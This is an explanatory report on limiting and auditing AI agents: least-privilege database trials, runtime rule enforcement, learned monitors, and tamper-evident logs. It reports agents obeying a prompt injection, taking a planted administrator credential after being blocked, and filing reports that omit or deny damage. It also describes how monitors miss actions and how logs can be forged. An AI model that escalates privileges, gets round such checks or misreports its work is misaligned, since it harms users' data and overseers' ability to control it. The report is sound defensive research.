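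The second part used live agents in 9,468 trials on nine engines. Most trials used four small open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and smaller runs used two other models. The tasks, such as reducing disk usage or cleaning up staging, contained hazards that the prompts didn't mention. A script compared the data before and after each trial, so the score didn't depend on the agent's own report, which can be wrong.

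None of these trials had a backup beyond what the engine keeps by default. The table gives the share of trials on the main tasks that ended in permanent loss, with 432 trials per engine for each type of account. The last two columns leave out one of the protected tables because it was a backup copy of the orders, stored next to the originals.

| Engine | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, least privilege | Original rows, default account | Original rows, least privilege |
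|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | not applicable | about 6% | not applicable |

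Cassandra had no permanent losses because its automatic snapshots made every loss recoverable. Agents still destroyed protected rows in 14% of trials with its default account. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database engine. With default accounts, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models.

Of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default accounts, 215 lost only the backup copy. Some agents dropped it to free up space. In most of these 215 trials, the agent was following its instructions, which told it to remove everything except the tables on a list that omitted the copy. The same mistake could delete the shop's own backups if the agent had access to them.

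Least privilege worked best where it blocked the operation that caused the loss. On Valkey, commands that empty a whole database caused nearly all the loss of original rows, and the restricted account couldn't run them. On PostgreSQL, the restrictions mainly protected the backup copy and didn't change the loss of original rows. With the default account, just over half of that loss came from a prompt injection in a customer-support note that told agents to delete every cancelled order, which the restricted account also had permission to do. In the disk-space task, when the engine blocked agents from dropping or emptying a table, they went on to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

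The vendor's standard restricted account therefore isn't enough for the shop. The shop's agent doesn't need to delete orders, because the order system can mark them as cancelled. The shop could deny it permission to delete any rows and let it change only an order's status, not its amount or address. The restrictions in the study interfered little with ordinary work where the researchers could measure the effect, lowering success on simple tasks by at most nine percentage points.

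Restricting an account doesn't help if the agent can get access to one with more permissions. The researchers left an administrator's credential where restricted agents might find it. Agents saw it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, nearly always after the engine had refused a request. In most of those 24 trials, the agent used the credential to finish its assigned task, but two of the trials resulted in permanent loss. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named this kind of privilege escalation as a risk of agents when it released the joint guidance in May.

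The percentages are a poor guide to what a current commercial agent would do, because the study tested none. All six models were small enough to run on one laptop. A larger model with 35 billion parameters lost protected rows about as often as one with 4 billion, but each trial in that comparison was run only once.

Some settings in the researchers' own test harness also affected the results. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but the harness cleared it before every trial. On Valkey, every connection started in the live data, and in 23 trials agents erased that data with a command meant for staging. The models' success rate on simple tasks was only 8% to 26% on Valkey, Kafka and MongoDB, so more skilled agents might behave quite differently on those engines.

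Several of the most useful figures come from analyses the researchers added after seeing the first results. These include the losses of original rows, the recovery figures for Cassandra and ClickHouse, and most of the findings on the administrator's credential. Each engine faced only about a dozen distinct tasks, and under the strictest statistical test, no single engine's reduction in lost original rows is clearly more than chance. Only three of the seven registered hypotheses passed, two of them largely because of how the researchers defined the setups.

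The case for least privilege therefore rests more on how permissions work than on the percentages, because an account without permission to drop a table can't drop it, whichever model is using it.

### Where the limits fail

A limit on the damage an agent can do is reliable only if it accounts for every credential the agent can reach. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and the token used in the PocketOS deletion came from an unrelated file. The shop can search its files for such tokens, but it might miss one. Giving tokens short lifetimes reduces this risk, because an expired token no longer grants access.

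Permissions also tend to grow, because engineers widen them in an emergency and forget to narrow them again. After a year of such additions, the shop's claim no longer matches what the agent can do. If permissions expire by default, engineers have to renew the ones they want to keep instead of remembering to remove the rest. The shop can also run a nightly script that uses the agent's credential on a test copy of the live system to attempt everything the agent shouldn't be able to do, and raises an alarm if anything succeeds. The copy must have the same permission settings as the live system, or the results won't apply to it.

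Backups can't undo a data leak or recall an email, so the shop has to limit these harms beforehand. It can make leaks smaller and less likely by masking names and addresses in the logs, restricting how many customer records the agent can read in an hour, and blocking connections to outside network addresses. It could also hold the agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, but this would help only if someone is watching and can cancel them.

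The hardest cases involve actions the agent is supposed to take. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on the joint guidance, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts in ways that look legitimate in the logs. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a rule allowing an agent to reach the payment system does not limit which payments it may make.

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund customers whose payments failed during an outage, up to $100 each. An agent that used all 200 of its daily actions on refunds could pay out $20,000 a day without exceeding that limit. A lower per-refund limit would reduce the total but block legitimate refunds for larger orders. To cap the daily total, the shop needs a rule based on how much the agent has already refunded that day.

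## Checking an agent's actions while it runs

To cap the day's refunds at $1,000, the shop needs a program that keeps the agent's trace and checks it before each refund. Checking a trace against a formal rule is called runtime verification, or runtime enforcement if the check can block or hold an action.

### One tool call through the checking layer

At 03:07 the shop agent concludes that a jammed queue is slowing the checkout. The queue holds card payments that failed once and are waiting for a second attempt. The agent proposes to empty it:

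```
purge_queue(name="payment-retries")
```

If this call runs, the shop loses those payments. A checking layer would handle it in four steps:

1. The harness passes the call to the checking layer instead of the tool. Only the layer can reach the tool's credential, so the agent has no other route to the queue.
2. The layer translates the call into a typed event, `destructive(payment-retries)`, and adds the time and the agent's identity. The shop can then write one rule for all destructive actions instead of one for each tool.
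3. The layer evaluates the event against the shop's policy, which requires an engineer's approval for this queue, and finds none.
4. The layer returns a verdict of allow, hold for review, or deny. In this case it holds the call and alerts the engineer on duty.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a layer that checks the actions of simulated military planning agents while they run. Each proposed action is translated into a record outside the agent, so a prompt injection may change what the agent proposes but not how the layer records it. The layer can only stop calls that reach the right rule. In one experiment, three tools for placing records bypassed a rule, and agents could use them to reach the result it was meant to prevent.

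### Rules on a single call

The simplest policies look only at the proposed call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for them. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The shop could write:

```
rule @inspect_purge
trigger purge_queue
check !queue_is_empty
enforce user_inspection
end
```

One rule, for example, asks a person to confirm before the agent purges a queue that isn't empty. Rules can also stop an action, run a different one, or have the model re-examine its plan. In tests, hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for simulated household robots missed 29% of the hazards, though about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous.

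AgentSpec lets a call through unless a rule stops it, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. A language model writes a list of allowed calls for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, conventional software that works out logical consequences, then determines whether the new list would allow anything the old one didn't. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once.

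Suppose the shop agent starts an incident with permission to read the checkout logs. Once the agent finds that the payment service has hung, the policy-writing model proposes adding permission to restart that service, and an engineer has to approve the change. Hostile text in a log might trick the model into proposing something worse, but it couldn't widen the permissions without the engineer's approval. An owner can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, but this would remove that protection. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

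### Rules on the whole trace

A rule on a single call can require approval for every purge, but it can't determine whether an engineer has already approved this one. That takes a temporal rule, which refers to the order or timing of events. The shop's rule is that every destructive action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object. In symbols:

□ ∀o (destructive(o) → ◆ approved(o))

The square means "at every point in the trace", ∀o means "for every object o", and the filled diamond means "now or at some earlier point".

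| Event | Time | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:02 | approved(session-cache) | Nothing to check |
| 2 | 03:04 | destructive(session-cache) | Satisfied, because of event 1 |
| 3 | 03:07 | destructive(payment-retries) | Violated, because the only approval so far is for the session cache |
| 4 | 03:15 | approved(payment-retries) | Too late to repair event 3 |

If the rule required only some earlier approval, without naming the object, event 3 would pass. In a live system, the layer would hold the purge from 03:07 until the engineer approved it at 03:15.

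The shop could also add a time limit, so that an approval given at 03:02 no longer covers a purge at 05:00. To enforce the refund cap, the layer similarly keeps a running total of the day's refunds and blocks any refund that would take it above $1,000.

### The MonPoly study

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested approval rules on traces of agent runs that other researchers had recorded. They replayed the traces through MonPoly, an existing program that checks traces against formulas like the one above. Five general rules required prior approval for destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

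| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, in which individually harmless calls build up to a harmful one | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The last row gives the false alarm rate per run, not per action. If the shop agent handles ten incidents a day, with about 20 actions each, false alarms at this rate would interrupt its work on about three of the ten. The researchers consider this acceptable for choosing which runs a person should look at, but not for blocking actions automatically.

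Two other monitors, one of which uses an algorithm with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, so MonPoly itself was not the problem. The problem was that the recorded runs lacked information the rules needed. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains did. Since almost no action could meet the approval requirement, the rules in effect flagged every risky type of action. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate users also transfer money, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings also had no timestamps, so the researchers could test rules with time limits only on traces they wrote themselves.

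Better record-keeping alone wouldn't have supplied the approvals, because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where users exchange several messages with the agent, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. The shop therefore has to build an approval step into the agent's work, as well as a place to record the approval.

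Rules became more precise when the trace contained useful history. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging all unapproved transfers, this rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, so the size of the reduction in false alarms is uncertain.

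Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues propose that harnesses record twelve fields for every event. For the proposed purge, the shop might record:

| Fields | Example | What the shop could check |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | 03:07, incident 2291 | Whether an approval is recent and belongs to this incident |
| actor, tool, action | shop agent, purge_queue, destructive | Which rules apply |
| object, recipient | payment-retries, none | Whether an approval covers this object, or data is going to a known recipient |
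| approval_id | none | Whether anyone approved the action |
| source, trust_domain | monitoring alert, internal | Whether the queue's name came from a trustworthy place |
| state_before, state_after | 212 payments waiting, 0 waiting | What the action changes |

Existing benchmarks record the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. A harness could record the rest with little extra work, because the information is available when the agent calls the tool.

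### Enforcing rules on live agents

A replay can't show how an agent reacts when a check stops it. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) tested temporal rules on running agents, using simulated customer service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each field has written procedures that permit some of the requested tasks and forbid others.

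| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Temporal rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The temporal rules blocked nearly everything they should have without making the agent less useful. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but the rules still blocked 98%. The conditions were favourable because the researchers derived the rules from the same explicit procedures that define the benchmark's right answers. The shop's procedures probably have gaps. Two of the three researchers also belong to a company whose software the system builds on.

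When the system blocks a call, it tells the agent what to do next, such as checking the refund policy first. Without that guidance, the agent may look for a way around the block. In one run of a small trial reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate refused seven attempts by an agent to purge a calendar. The agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

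Stopping the agent altogether also has a drawback. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared responses to broken rules across seven models. Blocking the call with a warning improved compliance in five of them. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four, partly because the agent had no chance to recover. However, the warning system let an identical call through on the second attempt, which the shop couldn't allow for a purge.

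### Models that judge other models' actions

Some conditions are hard to write as formulas. For example, conventional code can't easily check whether an agent told to "clean up the old jobs" has done more than the engineer asked. A learned monitor is a model that judges such cases.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the learned monitor in the company's coding agent. File reads and edits inside the project pass without a check. For other actions, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flagged. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This keeps the agent's arguments and hostile text in files from influencing the monitor directly, but it also prevents the monitor from checking where the agent found a value such as a job number.

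Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a further test on 1,053 dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on 253 actions from tasks such as restarting services and cancelling jobs. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tested other models as judges of 4,897 expert-labelled calls by security-testing agents.

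| Monitor and test | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's first tests | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Auto mode, stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ScopeJudge | 6% | about 12% |

The last two columns count actions, not runs. If the shop agent took 73 harmful actions a year, a monitor that missed 17% would let through about 12, and one that missed 81% would let through 59. A monitor that flagged 12% of acceptable actions would interrupt the agent about 24 times a day.

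The stress test resembles the shop agent's work most closely, but part of its high miss rate comes from actions that never reached the monitor. Among the 160 actions that did, the monitor missed 70.3% of the bad ones. The test also used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Anthropic's 52 actions include only cases that somebody noticed, so they may understate the miss rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

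In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated the user's request as permitting more than it did. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. *StepGuard* (2026) found that its monitor's false alarms came mainly from giving too much weight to sensitive tools or suspicious context, while many misses involved harm that emerged over several steps. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that stating policy boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms.

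A team can also combine rules with a model. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a model reviewed only the calls that an earlier check had flagged, including 26.5% of the harmless ones. The model wrongly released 1 of 238 malicious calls.

### Combining checks into one verdict

The shop needs a way to turn several results into one decision. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a runtime assurance contract, which specifies how evidence changes what an agent may do. Each mandatory check, or gate, returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or "unknown". The agent may act only if every gate passes:

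permit = (g₁ = 1) and (g₂ = 1) and … and (gₙ = 1)

The gates for the purge might be a valid approval, a recent backup and a complete event record. If the backup system doesn't respond, the status of the backup gate is unknown and the purge can't go ahead. An approval applies only to the versions of the action, context and rules that the engineer reviewed. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the agent must wait or stop.

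The alternative is to add up weighted risk scores and allow the action if the total is below a threshold. Zabolotnii cites a vendor's example with a threshold of 0.6, in which requests for credentials have a weight of 0.45. A message that is 85% likely to be requesting credentials therefore scores only 0.38 and passes if nothing else looks suspicious.

The vendor's settings allowed 56 of 63 invented coding actions that a policy should block, while the gates allowed none. But a score with a low enough threshold made the same decisions as the gates, and both depended on what their detectors could recognise. When another company's model wrote 79 new bad cases without seeing the gates, the gates allowed 35. Of the 62 cases within the gates' intended scope, 16 exposed real gaps.

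### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad event, such as a purge without approval, never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point in the run, so the monitor can stop the program just before it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Suppose a confirmation email must eventually follow every refund. However long the shop has waited, the email could still arrive, so a monitor can't establish a violation from an unfinished trace. With a ten-minute deadline, the monitor could detect a violation, but blocking the agent's other actions wouldn't send the email. The harness would have to send it or alert someone. Xiao and colleagues' system reminds the agent of unfinished obligations at the end of a session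 and records a failure if the agent doesn't meet them.

In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend for vehicles and robots, a monitor watches a capable learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified safe one when it detects danger. The shop's safe controller could be a short script that suspends the agent, restores the last working configuration and calls an engineer.

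This works only if the monitor switches control to the script while the script can still recover the system. The script also needs a safe state to return the system to. Doing nothing is safe when the task is a purge, but not when the shop is losing orders during an outage, so the engineers have to decide in advance which losses the script may allow.

### Changes between the check and the action

A correct verdict can become wrong before the action runs. The layer might find the retry queue empty at 03:07:00 and allow the purge, but a customer's payment could enter the queue a second later, just before the purge takes effect.

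Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this problem with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, including restarting jobs and deleting files. When they forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. When the database checked the safety condition as part of the write, none of 3,520 trials produced an unsafe write. The shop could use the same approach:

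```
UPDATE queues SET state = 'purged'
WHERE name = 'payment-retries' AND waiting = 0
```

If a payment has arrived and the database has updated the count, the condition is false and the statement changes nothing.

Another option is to block the action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This also prevented unsafe writes, but it blocked 80% of the actions that would still have been safe, because harmless updates change the version too. The harness must keep its own copy of the version number. When the check relied on the number in the agent's proposal instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models gave the wrong number.

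A condition inside the write covers only what its author included. The researchers added five hazards outside the stated conditions, and the check missed all five. Conditions that depend on another table or an outside service need further coordination.

### Where checks fail

The layer may not be able to determine what a call will do. A shell command, for example, can run almost any program, so its effect may be hard to predict from its text. *LEANGUARD* (2026) denies calls whose effects it can't determine. This rule is safe but restrictive. In one benchmark, it accounted for 2,310 of the 15,291 calls stopped during harmless tasks.

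The layer can instead try an action and check the result. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues apply each call to a copy of their simulated world and commit it only if the result satisfies the policy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a harness that rolls back commands that its approver blocks. Neither method can undo an email already sent outside the company.

Rules that rely on history also require that attackers can't write to that history. In the banking runs, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues added one line that made the attacker look like a known payee. The check then missed 94% of the runs it had flagged before. The attack stopped working when the monitor treated a payee as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This change didn't affect detection or false alarms. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat the improved rule.

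Other harm comes from what a message says. An agent uses the same email tool to send a customer dangerous advice as it does to send a helpful reply. On a benchmark with many such cases, the five general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records, along with 16.3% of safe ones. A learned monitor may do better on these cases, but it also makes errors.

Even a well-designed check is useless where nobody has connected it. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported gaps in a leading AI laboratory's monitoring of its internal agents.

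Finally, the policy may be wrong or incomplete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. In the ROGUE-AI replications, checks on tool calls also failed more often when the same harm took a different form. If the shop has kept complete traces, it can find some mistakes by replaying old incidents through a new rule before enforcing it. The replay would show which harmful actions the rule would have stopped and how many ordinary repairs it would have interrupted.

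## Audit trails that show what an agent did

The traces that a checking layer uses can also serve as an audit trail for people investigating an incident. The checking layer reads a trace within milliseconds and trusts the harness that wrote it, but an auditor or a court may read it a year later and have no reason to trust anyone at the company that ran the agent.

### What a record has to contain

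Suppose checkouts time out at 03:20 and the shop agent raises the limit on database connections from 200 to 400. Two days later, the warehouse reports that some orders from that night never arrived, and an engineer wants to know whether the change was to blame. A useful record of the action would look like this:

| Question | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model version acted? | Shop agent, harness 4.2, model version of 9 November, prompt fingerprint 7c1e | Agent's credential and harness |
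| On whose authority? | Standing permission from the order system's owner to change connection limits | Authorisation server |
| What had it read? | Alert 5530 and the checkout log from 03:02 to 03:20 | Harness |
| What did it do? | Set the connection limit to 400 at 03:21:08 | Checking layer |
| Which policy applied? | Incident rules, version 12, which allow any limit up to 500 | Checking layer |
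| What changed? | Connection limit from 200 to 400, and no other setting | Comparison of the configuration before and after |

Some of these entries also help with live monitoring, but others matter mainly afterwards. If the shop lowers the maximum to 300 in December, a reader who checks this action against the new rules will wrongly conclude that the agent broke them. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep every version of a definition and link each record to the version that applied at the time. The entry on what the agent had read helps an engineer tell whether the agent ignored a warning or never saw it.

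Engineers can't fill a gap in the record by running the agent again. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a model whose word choice is partly random may produce different output from the same input.

### The agent's own account

No entry in the sample record relies on the agent's description of its work. Kaya and colleagues compared agents' final reports with what had changed in the database. Of the 739 trials in which agents did damage, 149 (20.2%) left no usable account of it. The main cause, in 122 of those trials, was that the agent used up its 15 turns before it wrote a report.

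In another 26 of the 616 damaging trials with a report, the report missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums, because a script accepted any report that named the changed object, and the researchers reread only the 49 reports it flagged. Of those, 23 were accurate. The models were small, and false reports were much more common in some of the ROGUE-AI replications, so the rate probably depends heavily on the model and the task.

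Some agents accurately reported what they had done. In one trial, the database refused to let an agent delete a table, so the agent found an administrator's password, used it to delete the table and reported doing so. But an engineer can't know that such a report is honest without checking the database. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to work out what to restore by comparing the data before and after, not by asking the agent. The shop could still keep the agent's summary as a clue to why the agent acted, as long as the record labels it as the agent's statement.

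### Making tampering detectable

An engineer might later want to alter a record to hide a careless approval, or an attacker might want to alter one to remove evidence of a break-in.

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new records but blocks edits and deletions. It stops the agent and most staff from changing old records. However, an administrator who controls the storage may be able to lift the restriction, edit a record and restore the restriction, leaving an edited record that looks like any other.

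A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. Suppose the agent reads a log (record r₁), raises the connection limit (r₂) and restarts the payment service (r₃). The harness calculates:

h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

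If someone changes the 400 in record r₂ to 300, the record no longer matches its hash, h₂. If they also recalculate h₂, then h₃ no longer matches, because it depends on h₂. Removing r₂ or reordering the records also breaks the chain. But someone who removes r₃ and h₃ leaves a valid chain of two records, and someone with access to all the records and hashes can recalculate the whole chain.

The harness can sign each hash with a secret key, so that a forger needs the key too. This doesn't protect against whoever controls the key. According to the documentation for *cMCP*, an open-source gateway that checks and logs agents' tool calls, anyone with a software signing key can construct a valid chain after the fact. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their own system has the same weakness if an operator can access both the database and the signing service.

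A Merkle tree makes a long log easier to check. It combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With f₁ to f₄ as the separate fingerprints of four records, the calculation is:

a = H(f₁, f₂)

b = H(f₃, f₄)

root = H(a, b)

To prove that the third record is in the log, the shop gives an auditor that record, f₄ and a. The auditor calculates f₃, then b, then the root, and compares the result with the root the shop published earlier. For a year's 73,000 actions, the auditor would need at most 17 fingerprints and wouldn't see any other record. A similar calculation can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. A tree is no harder to forge than a chain, though, if only the shop holds the root.

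The shop therefore needs to give a copy to an outside party, for example by sending the latest root and the number of records every hour. If the shop later rewrote an old record or cut off the end of the log, the new log wouldn't match the outside copy. The copy can't prevent rewriting, and it doesn't protect records added since the last copy was sent. It also helps only if the outside party is independent. A draft submitted to the IETF gives this role to an "evidence custodian" that is separate from the agent's operator, holds the append-only log and issues a receipt for each record.

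Even an outside copy of the log won't show an action that was never logged. If the agent found an old token and used it outside the harness, every hash would still match. The shop can look for missing actions by comparing the agent's log with the database's own list of changes. Oswal and Cadeddu add that an exported log should state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and that it should be marked incomplete when the software can't determine this. They had to correct this in their own system.

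### Remote attestation

Hashes and outside copies protect a record after the harness has written it, but they don't stop the harness from writing a false one. Someone could replace the model or disable a check, and the altered software would still sign records that look in order. Sokolov compares such records to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Investigators also want a flight recorder that another company has built and sealed.

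Remote attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software ran on a machine, is meant to fill this role. Sokolov uses the IETF's architecture for it, called RATS, which separates the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier that checks it and the party that relies on the result. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. As the shop's server starts, a security chip stores a combined fingerprint of the programs that load, in order.
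2. An insurer that wants to rely on the shop's records sends the server a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the stored fingerprint together with the random number, using its own secret key.
4. An independent verifier checks the signature, the fingerprint and the random number.
5. The insurer decides whether to accept the records.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the checks in the fourth step. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the fingerprint must match an approved version, and the random number must be fresh so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

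Sokolov also included a fingerprint of the agent's action in the data the chip signs, which ties the record to the machine. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted a genuine record and detected a changed model fingerprint, a reused answer and a forged outcome. But the experiment used a software imitation of the chip and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint, so it shows only that the method can work.

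To attest a real model, an operator has to fingerprint the model file as the machine loads it. An operator that uses a vendor's hosted model never has that file. The operator could attest its own harness and checking layer, but only the vendor could provide evidence about the model.

### The TRACE specification

An auditor who deals with many companies would want this evidence in one format. The TRACE specification, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an attempt to provide that format. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it had taken on the specification. The company OPAQUE developed TRACE with Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and contributed it to the foundation.

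The project's own page, *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. One signature covers all of its parts.

| Part of the record | Content | Standard it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Signed container for the whole record | EAT, an IETF format for attestation claims |
| Agent | Name of the payment agent | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, version and a fingerprint of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, formats for listing components |
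| Machine | Type of chip and fingerprint of the software | None listed |
| Policy | Fingerprint and version of the rules, and whether the system enforced them | None listed |
| Data | Classification, here "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool use | Number of calls and a fingerprint of their transcript | MCP and A2A, protocols that agents use to reach tools and other agents |
| Build | Who built the software, and from what | SLSA |
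| Verdict | The verifier's result | EAR, an IETF draft |
| Public log | Link to an entry in an append-only log | SCITT, an IETF draft |

The sample contains a fingerprint of the tool calls rather than the calls themselves, so an engineer couldn't use the record to find out what the agent did unless the operator also kept the transcript.

The cMCP gateway is TRACE's reference implementation. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. The gateway fingerprints the policy at start-up, checks every tool call against the policy and produces a signed record when the session ends. A rogue administrator therefore could not swap the approved policy without changing the fingerprint.

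Siddique (2026) acknowledges in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a valid record doesn't show the policy was right. If the shop's policy allowed the agent to delete the orders table, TRACE would produce a valid record of the deletion. The gateway's evidence covers which tools the agent called and the policy decision on each call, but not yet what happened inside the tool. It also depends on attackers having no physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

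Readers also have to check how the gateway was configured. In advisory mode, it logs a policy violation but lets the call proceed. It can also run without special hardware, and its quick-start example does so in advisory mode. Records from such a setup might look much like those from a gateway that blocks violations and uses the hardware, but they would be far weaker evidence.

Other researchers want to attest behaviour as well as software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what the shop's owner wants to know, but it depends on someone setting the right limits.

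TRACE's developers have a commercial interest in it. OPAQUE sells the confidential computing that TRACE relies on, and AMD and Intel make the chips. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, proposes that anyone should be able to produce the evidence for free, while vouching for it at scale would be a business, as with website certificates. He concedes that this could concentrate power and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest user.

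The Linux Foundation's neutral governance is supposed to reduce that risk, but the arrangements seem unsettled. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition. The specification was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, though downloads don't show how many companies use it in production.

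### Shared credentials and chains of agents

If the shop adds a second agent for refunds and both agents log in to the database as "orders-service", the database's log can't show which agent deleted 40 orders. Giving each agent its own credentials solves this if the log takes the agent's identity from the credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that some software instead accepts a name that the agent sends with its request, which would let the agent choose whose name appears in the log.

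An action is harder to attribute when one agent asks another to perform it. If the incident agent asks the refund agent to repay customers, the payment system records only the refund agent. An engineer can trace a payment back to the person who authorised it only if every record identifies the request that led to the action and the authority passed on with that request. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes tamper-evident logs that record such handovers across organisations.

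In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made part of this easier by specifying how to attach a common identifier to a request and everything that follows from it. But the same release lets any server handle any request, so, as Siddique notes, no single component records the whole sequence. The shop would have to assemble it from several logs, and if a delivery company's agent did some of the work, one of those logs would belong to the delivery company.

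Attestation for groups of agents is also at an early stage. The first version of TRACE focuses on current agent designs and leaves multi-agent systems for later. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a proposal to run several agents on one protected virtual machine and combine their fingerprints into a single attested identity. This setup would suit agents at the same company better than agents at different companies.

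### Full records and privacy

A full record of what the agent read would include customers' names, addresses and perhaps card details that someone pasted into a support message. The audit trail could then become a second customer database that nobody can delete from. If the shop leaves this material out, it may not be able to show that hostile text in a customer's message misled the agent.

One compromise is to record less about actions the organization hasn't yet classified. When an agent attempts an unknown type of action, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the names of its parameters, such as "recipient", but never their values. The IETF draft on evidence custodians lets an operator remove a value before signing the record but keep its hash. If the original value turns up elsewhere, an investigator can check it against the hash.

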